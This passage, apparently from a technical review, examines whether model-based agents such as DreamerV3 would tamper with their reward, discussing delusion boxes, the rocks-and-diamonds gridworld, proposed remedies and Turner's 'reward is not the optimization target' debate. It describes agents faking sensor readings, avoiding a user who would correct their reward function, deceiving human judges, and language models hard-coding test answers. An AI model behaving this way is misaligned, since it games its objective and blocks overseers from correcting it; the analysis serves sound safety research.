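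The reward-maximising agent has one advantage over the goal seeker and the prediction seeker, because it needs to overwrite only the reward in each observation and can still see what is going on around it. Ring and Orseau use this in the second half of their paper, where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. The agent's reward is already at the maximum, so changing its code could lower the reward but not raise it. They describe a simple case in which the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

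### The AIXIjs demonstration

For the master's thesis *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small approximations of these agents that run in a web browser. They search grid mazes for a tile that dispenses reward, and plan by sampling possible futures. In the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely.

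The agent explored the maze normally until the new tile came within the six steps its planner looked ahead. It then gave up its search and went straight to the tile. Once there, it received the same enormous reward for every action and did nothing useful.

The agent set off for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included what the tile does. The demonstration shows how a planner uses a delusion box it knows about, but not how an agent would discover one. The reward is so large that the agent would go for the tile even if it thought the tile was very unlikely to work.

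Aslanides also tested the knowledge seekers by placing a tile that emits random observations next to their starting point. The agents that seek unlikely observations stayed to watch it and stopped exploring. The agent that seeks changes in its own beliefs ignored the noise and explored normally.

### Does an actor value only what it observes?

A Dreamer actor's training score has much the same flaw as the planner's utility. The replay buffer records rewards after they have passed through any delusion box, so once it contains experience of a working box, imagined training will favour using the box, as it came to favour door C.

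In the real environment, however, the actor doesn't observe its reward. DreamerV3's encoder receives the observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, which doesn't include the reward. If somebody fixed a trained agent's reward signal at 1 and left the images alone, the actor would behave exactly as before unless it was trained further. Ring and Orseau's planner would have the new reward in its history at the next step and could plan differently straight away.

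Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, classify the delusion box as tampering with the reward function's inputs rather than the function itself. They note that tampering can occur when an agent takes its reward-optimising actions in the environment that computes the reward. A Dreamer agent instead optimises predicted reward through imagined actions, which can't touch a sensor. Its real actions can, but they don't update the actor directly. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to hold in some form for agents that collect data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details to later work.

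### Does it plan?

Hibbard, who proposed defining utility over a learned model of the world, points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments don't depend on how the agent calculates its probabilities. They still hold if a single learned model replaces AIXI's mixture of all possible programs. So the fact that a Dreamer agent has one imperfect world model doesn't affect the argument.

Nothing in a Dreamer agent compares all possible plans, and that does matter. The ideal planner does this before every action, so its behaviour changes as soon as $P$ makes the box the better option. The actor has to find the box by trial and error in imagined rollouts. Suppose switching on the box takes three unusual actions in a row, and the actor takes each of them one time in a hundred. Only one rollout in a million would then begin with all three. DreamerV3 trains on 1,024 replayed states at a time. Even if every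 one of them lay right beside the box and started a rollout, the sequence would open a rollout only about once in a thousand training steps. Until then, the actor would ignore the box even if the model predicted its effects perfectly.

Imagined training has a similar threshold. Suppose the model predicts that pressing a button switches on the box in a fraction $p$ of rollouts and achieves nothing in the rest, while ordinary work earns 0.5. Pressing the button then earns more on average if $p$ is above 0.5. But $p$ is a frequency in the model's predictions that reflects how often such actions worked in the recordings, whereas $P$ is the planner's confidence that a box exists, which one good demonstration could raise a lot.

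Not planning does little to stop an agent from learning the wrong behaviour once it has experienced it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two agents without a planner, A2C and Rainbow, on small games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. Both agents learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. Most of those games don't involve tampering, but in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), trained agents solved their task in 2 of 80 runs when they could tamper with their reward, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't.

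### Does it know about the box?

Imagined training can favour a delusion box only if operating the box in some rollout leads to a high predicted reward or a high estimate from the critic. A trained world model could produce such a rollout if its recordings show the box in use, either because the agent stumbled on it or because a human demonstrator used it. It could also extrapolate from other situations. Otherwise, the forecast for operating the box is mediocre.

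Extrapolation doesn't require any understanding of sensors. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt. The robot has never covered its lens, but it has driven through dark rooms, where the camera detected no dirt and the reward was high. Its world model may well predict that covering the lens darkens the image, and the reward head may then predict a high reward. The first real attempt would confirm this prediction. A model could also predict a high reward from covering the microphone, which doesn't affect the reward. Real attempts would then correct the prediction, as they did for door B.

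Some delusion boxes are much harder to predict by extrapolating from experience. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through specific sequences of actions. A capable agent could use this to set its own score. But if a world model is trained only on ordinary play, its training data contain no evidence that those sequences do anything special. Everitt and colleagues argue that an advanced learning system could in principle find such exploits, since humans can see how they work. They also say that current agents mostly lack the ability to tamper seriously.

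An ideal learner can also find the box by looking for it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never tell whether its designers cared about the outcome the reward was meant to indicate or about the sending of the reward itself. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives the example of an operator in Oxford who enters the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent may suspect that its reward is whatever number is typed, while giving some weight to a more benign explanation. A purely Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting with the keyboard to learn which explanation is right, because it could then adopt the strategy that fits.

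A DreamerV3 actor has no comparable reason to experiment. The agent's single reward head doesn't represent competing explanations for the recorded reward, and the small exploration bonus isn't designed to answer any particular question. The actor will tamper only by accident until the world model predicts that tampering increases reward.

### Does it look far enough ahead?

A delusion box is attractive because it gives reward at every step, so a very short-sighted agent might not go to it. DreamerV3 is less short-sighted. With its discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth about 333, and a reward of 0.5 at every step is worth about 167. If the agent has to take $n$ unrewarded steps to reach a box that then gives a reward of 1 at every step, going to the box is worth $0.997^n \times 333$. This stays above 167 for up to 230 steps, or about eleven and a half seconds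 of play in Minecraft.

Most of those steps lie beyond a 15-step rollout, so the critic first has to propagate the box's value back from nearby states to more distant ones. Aslanides's agent ignored the tile until it was six steps away. A Dreamer actor could learn to approach a box from much further away, but only after a lot of training on states closer to it.

### False observations and false forecasts

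While a real delusion box is running, the agent's observations are false, but its world model can learn to predict them perfectly. When the world model itself is wrong, as in BorderWorld, the agent's accurate observations contradict the model's forecasts.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simple example of false observations, a game where the agent has to water tomatoes. Its reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and stepping on a bucket makes all of them look watered. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the game. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao hadn't told the model what the game rewards, so the gap doesn't show that it understood what the bucket does.

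False forecasts can also produce behaviour that researchers call delusional. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose models generate states that the agent can't reach. In the test game, the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster, and it can't drop either item. The model may generate a state in which the agent has neither item when it already carries both. That state exists in the game, and the agent may have been in it before, but it can't go back. Zhao and colleagues list DreamerV3 among the methods that assume the agent can reach any state its model generates. They also warn that such states can badly distort the value estimates of agents that train on simulated experience.

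Their remedy is an extra network that learns how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed state and rejects states the agent can't reach. This could stop an agent from pursuing a goal that exists only in its model. It wouldn't stop the agent from using a real delusion box, because the agent can reach the box and the forecasts about it are correct.

### Why the prediction seeker is a poor comparison

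A Dreamer agent learns to predict observations, but the prediction loss trains only its world model, and nothing in the actor's own loss rewards it for making observations easier to predict. The actor therefore differs from Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, which would have a reason to make its observations dull, for example by pointing its camera at a blank wall. Staring at the wall might lower a Dreamer agent's prediction loss, but the actor wouldn't learn to do it unless it also raised the predicted return.

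Designers could create this link by adding a predictability term to the actor's training reward. If they added a bonus for surprise instead, the actor might get stuck watching noise, as Aslanides's agents did.

The closest thing to the prediction seeker's trick happens inside the world model. One of its loss terms pulls the encoder's codes towards the dynamics predictor's predictions, so the encoder can make prediction easier by leaving information out of the latent state. In the extreme case, the codes would be trivial to predict and contain almost no information about the observation. Hafner and colleagues guard against this by switching off the two terms that match codes and predictions whenever they fall below about 1.44 bits, so training concentrates on reconstructing observations and predicting rewards. If the codes did collapse this way, the actor would have less information to act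 on, but it still wouldn't gain anything by seeking predictable observations.

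## Whether judging predicted states removes the incentive to tamper with reward

Ring and Orseau's planner uses the delusion box because its utility depends only on what it observes. Several researchers have tried to remove the incentive to do this by having the agent score its estimate of the state of the world instead of the rewards or images it receives. A faked observation would then raise the score only if it also misled the agent about the world. These proposals also depend on where the scoring function comes from. DreamerV3's reward head seems to meet the first condition, since it scores latent states predicted by the world model, but it learns its scoring function from the reward signal, which an agent could tamper with.

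### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard made the proposal in reply to the delusion box. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the model's internal state:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $q$ is the most probable model given that history, $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's internal states, and $u_q$ scores $h$ and $z$ together. Hibbard's motivating example is a pair of dogs resting out of sight in the kitchen. Their owner cares about their actual condition rather than their appearance, and so has a reason to avoid any delusion that would hide that condition.

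One of the worked examples has a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent can observe the switch directly, and it scores 1 each time it guesses the next value correctly. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. A delusion box would let the agent write its own observations and make every guess look right. But the utility depends on the switch in the model, and an agent that blinds itself loses track of the switch and scores only 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. Hibbard proves the same result for a variable that the agent never observes directly and has to infer.

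In both examples, the agent avoids the box because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because it can predict everything without looking. The agent also can't affect the environment's variables in either example, so it can only watch and guess. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

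The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that they supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and assumes there is an algorithm that can match it to some structure in the model. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps learning until something does.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that the model has to be accurate. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. Hibbard reasonably treats this as a much simpler failure than wireheading, but training inside a world model tends to produce it, because the actor learns to prefer whatever the model overrates.

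### A delusion function between true and observed reward

Writing a utility function over a neural network's internal states is hard because nobody knows in advance what those states will mean. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) therefore let the agent learn its utility function from reward, and looked for a way to do this without giving the agent a reason to fake the reward.

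In their formalism, a state $s$ has a true reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the utility function the designers have in mind. The agent receives

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the delusion function, which is part of the state. With an intact sensor, $d_s$ returns its input unchanged. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

The agent holds two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in state $s$, with the effect of any delusion included. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that assign $r$ to $s$. Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action $a$ only if the two agree in every state the action might lead to:

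$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r$$

The chess example shows what this constraint prevents. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. Both value a neutral position at 0. Without the constraint, the agent's best plan is to lose on purpose, which is easier than winning, and fix its sensor at 1. It would then observe a reward of 1 after a loss, conclude from the reading it had fixed that losing is good, and value the plan at 1.

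The constraint rules out this plan, because the agent is certain to observe 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the true reward for losing. It can still lose with an intact sensor, which is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, for the actions it permits, the constraint removes observed reward from the agent's objective:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

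In a toy version with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

These results cover a single action followed by a single reward. They also require the two sets of beliefs to match whenever the sensor is intact, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that. The constraint still allows some delusions. In the neutral position, the agent may fix its sensor at 0, because it expects to see 0 there anyway.

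Everitt and Hutter also found a gap in Hibbard's argument. The sensor is part of the world, so a utility function over states can reward the state of the sensor. They give the example

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s(u'(s))$$

where $u'$ is some ordinary utility function. An agent that maximises $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ scores states of the world and wireheads all the same, because the states in which its sensor reads 1 are the ones it values most. Evidence from rewards can't eliminate this candidate either, since it fits every observed reward, tampered or not. A network that learns to score states by predicting observed reward is therefore in danger of learning exactly this function.

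### Using today's reward function to judge the future

For tampering with the reward function itself, as opposed to its inputs, Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the reward function in force at time $t$, and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives in state $S_t$. A standard agent planning at time $k$ maximises the left-hand sum, while an agent that optimises its current reward function maximises the right-hand one:

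$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The formulas for the two agents differ only in the subscript that marks which reward function scores future states. Suppose a cleaning robot could rewrite its reward function to give 10 in every state. A standard agent expects 10 at every step after the rewrite. The other agent scores the same future with its current function, which gives no reward for a dirty floor, so it gains nothing from the rewrite. Similarly, Hibbard proves that agents that change their own program only when the change is a strict improvement never replace their utility function, because they use the existing one to assess the replacement.

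But changing the reward function would also change how the agent behaves later. The agent can take that change into account when it plans, or it can plan as if it would keep following its current reward function whatever happens. The choice makes a large difference in a small gridworld that Everitt and colleagues call rocks and diamonds.

The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and receives reward for what lies in a goal area. The designers want diamonds to earn 1 and rocks to cost 1, but the initial reward function has rocks and diamonds the wrong way round. A user stands on one tile and corrects the function when the agent steps there. Two other tiles each flip the sign of the reward, one for rocks and one for diamonds. With one rock and one diamond within reach, the agents end up as follows:

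| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Reward per step by the designers' function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| Current function, considers later changes | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Current function, ignores later changes | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent flips the diamond tile so that both objects earn 1. The agent that considers later changes to its reward function has no incentive to do this, because its current function would still subtract 1 for the diamond. But it also avoids the user, because a correction would make it collect diamonds from then on, which its current function penalizes. So it doesn't inflate its reward, but it keeps a faulty reward function from being fixed, and in this example it does worse by the designers' function than the agent that tampers.

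The agent that ignores later changes has no reason to flip the tiles or to avoid the user. It sets out to collect rocks, passes the user on the way, and switches to diamonds once the user has corrected it. But its objective gives it no reason to look for the user, so if the shortest path to the rock didn't pass the user, it would collect the rock.

Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions behind these results. The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also score a future state by that state alone, regardless of which reward function will be in force then. Under these two assumptions, the agent that ignores later changes to its reward function has no incentive to influence it. The agent that considers such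 changes has an incentive only to keep the function as it is, provided that the function also carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

Everitt and colleagues draw conclusions about what would benefit an agent that pursues the stated objective. They don't address whether a trained network adopts that objective. Their remedy also doesn't help if the reward function was wrong from the start and nobody corrects it.

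### Tampering with inputs and beliefs

Judging predicted states with the current reward function doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if the agent can feed that function false information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, as if the agent had taped a picture to its camera lens. A standard agent covers its whole view with fakes and walks to the goal area. The current reward function would count the fakes too, so an agent that uses it to judge predicted states would do the same.

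A reward function that receives the agent's entire history could detect the difference. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent took one step up, moved right and then stopped, which is the best way to deliver the real diamond. But if designers could write down the right sequence of actions, they would have little need for a reward function.

Everitt and colleagues' more practical remedy builds on Hibbard's. The reward function scores the agent's belief state, which is the summary of past actions and observations that its predictive model uses to forecast what comes next, such as the internal state of a recurrent network. In the gridworld, a fifth fake diamond clears the lens and the real scene reappears. To predict this correctly, a model must track the real diamond's position while the fakes cover it. The belief state would then represent the real diamond separately from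 the fakes, and a reward function could count only the real one.

Judging predicted states moves the weak point to the predictive model, because the model determines what a belief state means. Suppose one model encodes 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would return 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other, even though the world and the agent's belief about it are the same. An agent could therefore raise its reward by changing its model instead of the world.

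Everitt and colleagues solve this as before, by using the current predictive model to judge future beliefs. An agent that considers later changes to its model may then want to prevent them, including further training that would make the model more accurate. An agent that ignores such changes has no incentive to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Even then, if the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can collect unearned reward by getting into those states.

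### What Dreamer's reward head learns to score

Everitt and colleagues give pseudocode for an agent that combines these remedies. The agent imagines the belief states that each policy would lead to, scores them with the current reward function, and picks the policy with the highest total. DreamerV3's imagined training is very similar, since the world model and reward head stay fixed while the actor imagines a rollout.

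So a Dreamer actor gains nothing from a plan to change its own reward head. Some behaviour might produce recordings that raise the head's outputs after retraining, but no imagined rollout includes that retraining, so the behaviour gets no credit for the increase. In this respect, the actor is like the agent that ignores later changes.

But the pseudocode takes its reward function as given, whereas Hafner and colleagues fit DreamerV3's reward head to replayed rewards. Each recorded reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, the output of the reward function in use at the time. If the latent state reveals which function that was, the most accurate head's predictions depend on it. Dreamer then maximises an estimate of the same sum of rewards as the standard agent, even though it scores predicted states.

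Suppose the gridworld agent has explored enough to record steps with the diamond tile flipped and both objects in the goal area. The recorded reward for those steps is 2, so the reward head learns to output 2 for the corresponding latent states. The original reward function would score the same scene as 1 − 1 = 0. Imagined training therefore favours flipping the tile if it uses the retrained head, but not if it uses the original function.

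The same conclusion follows in Everitt and Hutter's notation. The rewards in the replay buffer are $d_s(\check r)$, so a reward head that predicts them perfectly has learned $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. Dreamer therefore protects the reward head, which is inside the computer, but not the sensor or scoring program outside it, where reward tampering happens.

### Freezing the head, retraining it, or asking people

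Designers could keep the architecture and change what the head learns from. In the earlier example of three doors, A was honestly good, B looked better than it was, and C led to a switch that fixed the reward sensor at 1. Suppose the agent has now opened every door many times:

| Reward head | A | B | C | Door the actor prefers | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen before anyone opened C | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | B | 0.2 |
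| Retrained on observed reward | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | C | 0 |
| Trained on accurate human judgements | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | A | 0.8 |

Freezing the head keeps the actor away from C but leaves the mistake about B in place, and retraining does the reverse.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski ran this comparison on four gridworlds and three simulated robots in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). Each task had an unintended way to collect observed reward. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changed the observed reward for rocks from −1 to 10. They trained a reward model on data without tampering and then froze it. In five of the seven tasks, the resulting agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

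In the other two, errors in the frozen model caused failures. One was a gridworld where a shortcut crosses a punishment cell, and the observed penalty depends on whether a supervisor is present. The clean data always included the supervisor, and the agent with the frozen model exploited the supervisor's absence. The other was a four-legged robot. In one run, its predicted return climbed far above what it could achieve while its true performance collapsed. Freezing the reward model kept it from learning to assign high reward to tampering, but also kept new data from correcting its errors.

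Opryshko and colleagues' own method keeps retraining the reward model but screens the data it learns from. When a new reward differs enough from the prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new recording and one without. It scores the two policies with its current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the recording only if including it doesn't lower the score. In rocks and diamonds, a copy trained on the reward of 10 starts pushing rocks, which the current model scores badly, so the agent discards the recording. With this screening, agents came close to the performance of those trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, although training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

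The copies need time to change their behaviour. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies before and after a single training step, the check didn't reliably prevent tampering. The policy changed only after the critic had started assigning higher value to the new behaviour, and by then the reward model had also learned to reward it.

They also prove that if the agent's estimates for both copies are within $\epsilon$ of the return that the designers intend, the check rejects any recording that would lower the intended return by more than $2\epsilon$. But no recording measures the intended return, so this accuracy has to come from clean starting data. The researchers therefore trained the agents first in safe versions of the gridworlds, with the exploit removed. In their simplest gridworld, 300 steps of this safe training were enough, and without it the method did no better than ordinary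 training.

This kind of screen can also block legitimate corrections. The agent could keep recording failures behind door B as long as it still preferred B afterwards. Once another failure would make it prefer A, the current model would predict a fall from slightly more than 0.8 to 0.8, and the screen would reject the recording. The prediction for B would then stay just above 0.8, although the door is worth 0.2. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting model can entrench bad preferences.

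Their agents learned from recorded transitions, not inside a world model, and in most tasks the researchers used the true dynamics to score the copies. In DreamerV3, freezing the reward head would raise a further problem because the encoder keeps training. The latent state for a given situation can change, and the frozen head would still predict reward from what each latent state used to represent, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Designers could avoid this by repeatedly refitting the head to the same clean recordings while the encoder trains.

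Even with the reward head frozen, observed reward could still reach the actor through the critic. DreamerV3's critic trains partly on recorded rewards, so it would learn that states after successful tampering are valuable, and the actor would learn from its estimates. The designers would have to remove that part of the critic's loss or replace the recorded rewards with the frozen head's outputs. They would also have to choose when to freeze the head, because one frozen before the agent found its first diamond in Minecraft would have no example of the reward that matters most.

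Dreamer 4 avoids some of this by training in stages. Hafner and colleagues fit its reward head to recorded data before imagined training begins, so the actor can't produce new tampering data for the head to learn from. If the people in the recordings never tampered with the reward, the recordings contain no direct evidence that tampering increases it. The head may still extrapolate and predict high reward for tampering, as with the cleaning robot that covers its lens.

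Human judgements can correct both B and C, as long as people see what really happened. But a reward head trained on those judgements predicts what people will say about an outcome, so the actor can gain reward by deceiving the judges instead of the sensor. For example, a door E might have only a convincing picture of treasure behind it. If the judges see only the camera image, they give E a 1, and imagined training favours E just as it favoured C.

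Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to reduce the incentive to manipulate such feedback. The first agent treats people's responses as evidence about a fixed intended reward function, so distorting them would only make it worse informed. This works only if its designers have correctly specified how the responses depend on the intended function. The usual assumption that people act more or less rationally doesn't cover responses that the agent has corrupted. The second agent uses the reward function it would have received if it had followed a safe, fixed policy. In rocks and diamonds, a policy of walking to the user and staying there would lead to the correct function, so the agent uses that function however it actually behaves.

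A plain Dreamer head does neither. It treats each label as the correct answer for the latent state that came with it. People can also give feedback on the dynamics. *RENEW* (2026) uses human preferences to repair a learned dynamics model that a policy could exploit. This addresses forecasts of states that would never occur, such as an imagined grasp that fails in reality, but not how to score states that do occur.

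### When the latent state leaves out what matters

The reward head can't distinguish between situations that have the same latent state, even if every label is correct. Suppose a real diamond and a good picture of one produce identical latent states, and people correctly label the diamond 1 and the picture 0. If eight out of ten examples are real, the head's best prediction is 0.8 for both. The actor then has no reason to prefer the diamond and will choose the picture if it is easier to reach.

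A commenter on the LessWrong post *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* raised a general form of this objection. An agent can evaluate its utility function only on approximations of the environment, and it selects those approximations because they predict sensory inputs correctly, not because they get the utility right. A model can be very good at predicting sensory inputs and still be poor at getting the utility right.

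The objection applies directly to DreamerV3, because its performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct observations. A diamond that fills a few pixels adds little to the reconstruction loss, however much the designers care about it. The gradient from the reward head can push the encoder to keep such a detail, but only if the detail is detectable in the observations so far and affects the rewards or labels that the head learns to predict.

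Dreamer's recurrent memory helps here because a latent state can carry information that the current image lacks. If the agent taped a picture to its lens two seconds ago, the memory could still represent the real scene behind it. Training encourages the model to retain this information if the real scene will reappear. But DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps, or 3.2 seconds of Minecraft, so there is little direct pressure to retain it through a much longer deception.

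Opryshko and colleagues found the same limit in the tomato-watering game, where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered. Their screening worked there only when they gave the agent a transition model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. A learned model might learn to track that state from recordings in which the agent steps off the bucket and the dry tomatoes become visible again, but an agent that has already learned to stay on the bucket would stop producing those recordings.

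## The dispute over whether training on reward produces reward seeking

Everitt and colleagues worked out what an agent would gain from tampering if it pursued a given objective. Whether training on reward gives a network that objective is a separate question, which alignment researchers have debated for years, mostly in posts and comments on the forum LessWrong. Much of the debate has been in response to *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

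### Turner's argument

Turner's argument starts with credit assignment, the part of learning that works out which decisions led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever computations recognised the trash and moved the arm. The robot may later learn that the button causes this strengthening, but that gives it no reason to seize the button, because training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek button presses.

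DreamerV3's actor loss works in much the same way. In Minecraft, an update that makes an action more likely could strengthen a computation that recognises iron ore or one that estimates reward.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. The definition covers only behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. The earlier three-door example doesn't test for it, because door A gives both the intended outcome and a reward of 0.8. A test would need a door that leads to the intended outcome but gives no reward. Instead of that door, a reward optimizer would choose door C, which has the switch that fixes the reward sensor, and it would make similar choices elsewhere.

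Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. Turner cites evolution as a counterexample, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* does, and adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

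This reply depends on the reward matching the intended task during training. Suppose people rate flattering answers slightly higher. An AI that aims at high ratings would then often score better than one that aims at good answers, so training could favour the AI that aims at ratings. A small, frequent mismatch like this is a bigger problem for Turner's argument than a reward button the agent never reaches.

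Turner also argues that an agent may never try the most rewarding option. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, but only if they explore thoroughly enough. A person who explored that thoroughly would eventually try any sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world, and become addicted. People avoid such drugs partly because they can foresee that the drugs would change what they care about, and Turner expects an intelligent agent to avoid its reward button for the same reason.

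A Dreamer actor has less of this protection. DreamerV3's random choices eventually lead it to open door C, and imagined training could reinforce covering a camera lens before the agent has tried it. The actor also can't learn to avoid experiences that would change it, because no imagined rollout includes a training update.

In September 2023, Turner added a note to the essay saying that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it receives, without a learned model of the environment. According to the essay itself, Turner had also considered a few model-based designs and thought that the main lessons applied to them, although the design would affect which values an agent developed. Dreamer has a learned model, but DreamerV3 trains its actor with Reinforce, one of the methods named in the note. Turner's account of how updates work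 therefore applies to the actor, with predicted return in place of reward.

### What Turner revised

By 2025, language models were often exploiting flaws in their tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to software tests. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that these exploits don't refute the original essay. Finding an unintended solution is specification gaming, whereas a reward optimizer would try to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

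Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, that an agent would learn about its task before it learned about reward, so its main goals would form first. A language model has already read about reward when its reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. It has also read that clever AIs pursue reward, and may imitate them. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

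The withdrawn argument is stronger for a Dreamer agent, which starts with random weights and hasn't been trained on text. But the argument doesn't hold completely, because the reward head starts learning to predict reward with the first recordings. The latent state therefore contains information about reward early on, even if the actor makes no explicit use of it.

Turner also set out what would count as evidence of a reward optimizer. Given a choice between completing a task and getting a higher reward signal, a system would have to choose the higher signal more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations telling the system to maximise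 reward.

A second, stricter prediction concerns whether reward seeking comes from reinforcement learning or from reading about AI. One way to settle this is to try to reproduce the result in a model trained without any text about AI. A Dreamer agent trained only on images would meet that condition, so it is a cleaner test subject than a language model.

Commenters on the essay debate how much the distinction matters. One thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to solve the task, but that their idea of the task is closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. Such models wouldn't necessarily overwrite their reward, but the commenter expects some of the same dangers if the trend continues. Another asks why it would matter whether an AI is a true reward optimizer, since it would rarely get a chance to overwrite its reward. A third answers that developers who expected a reward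 optimizer would put much more effort into securing the reward function.

### Search and its cache

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that Turner's conclusion fails for agents that plan. Branwen's main example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games such as Go and chess. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations, using a network to estimate how good each position is. The reward depends only on who wins.

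If the network overrates capturing pieces, a short search might choose a capture that loses the game. A search long enough to reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner, would show that the capture was a mistake. With unlimited search, the network's errors would no longer matter. Branwen notes that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because that makes a win more certain and the margin doesn't count. On this view, the network is a cache of search results, which saves the program from computing them again but doesn't change what the search computes.

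Turner replies that AlphaZero is still extremely good without its search, so the network must account for much of its skill. The network may have learned to favour something that usually accompanied winning. Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on reward. The disagreement over AlphaZero is therefore largely about how much the search contributes, and whether AlphaZero's behaviour with unlimited search predicts its behaviour with a few seconds per move well.

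Branwen's convergence argument would lead to a different conclusion for a Dreamer agent. AlphaZero searches with the real rules of the game, so the reward at the end of a line of play is correct. A search through a learned world model ends with the reward head's output or the critic's estimate, either of which can be wrong. More search would find the highest predicted return more reliably, even when the prediction is wrong, as it is for door B's predicted reward of 1.0.

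DreamerV3 also does not run a search whose results the actor could store, even during training. If the actor is a cache, its contents come from trial and error inside the world model.

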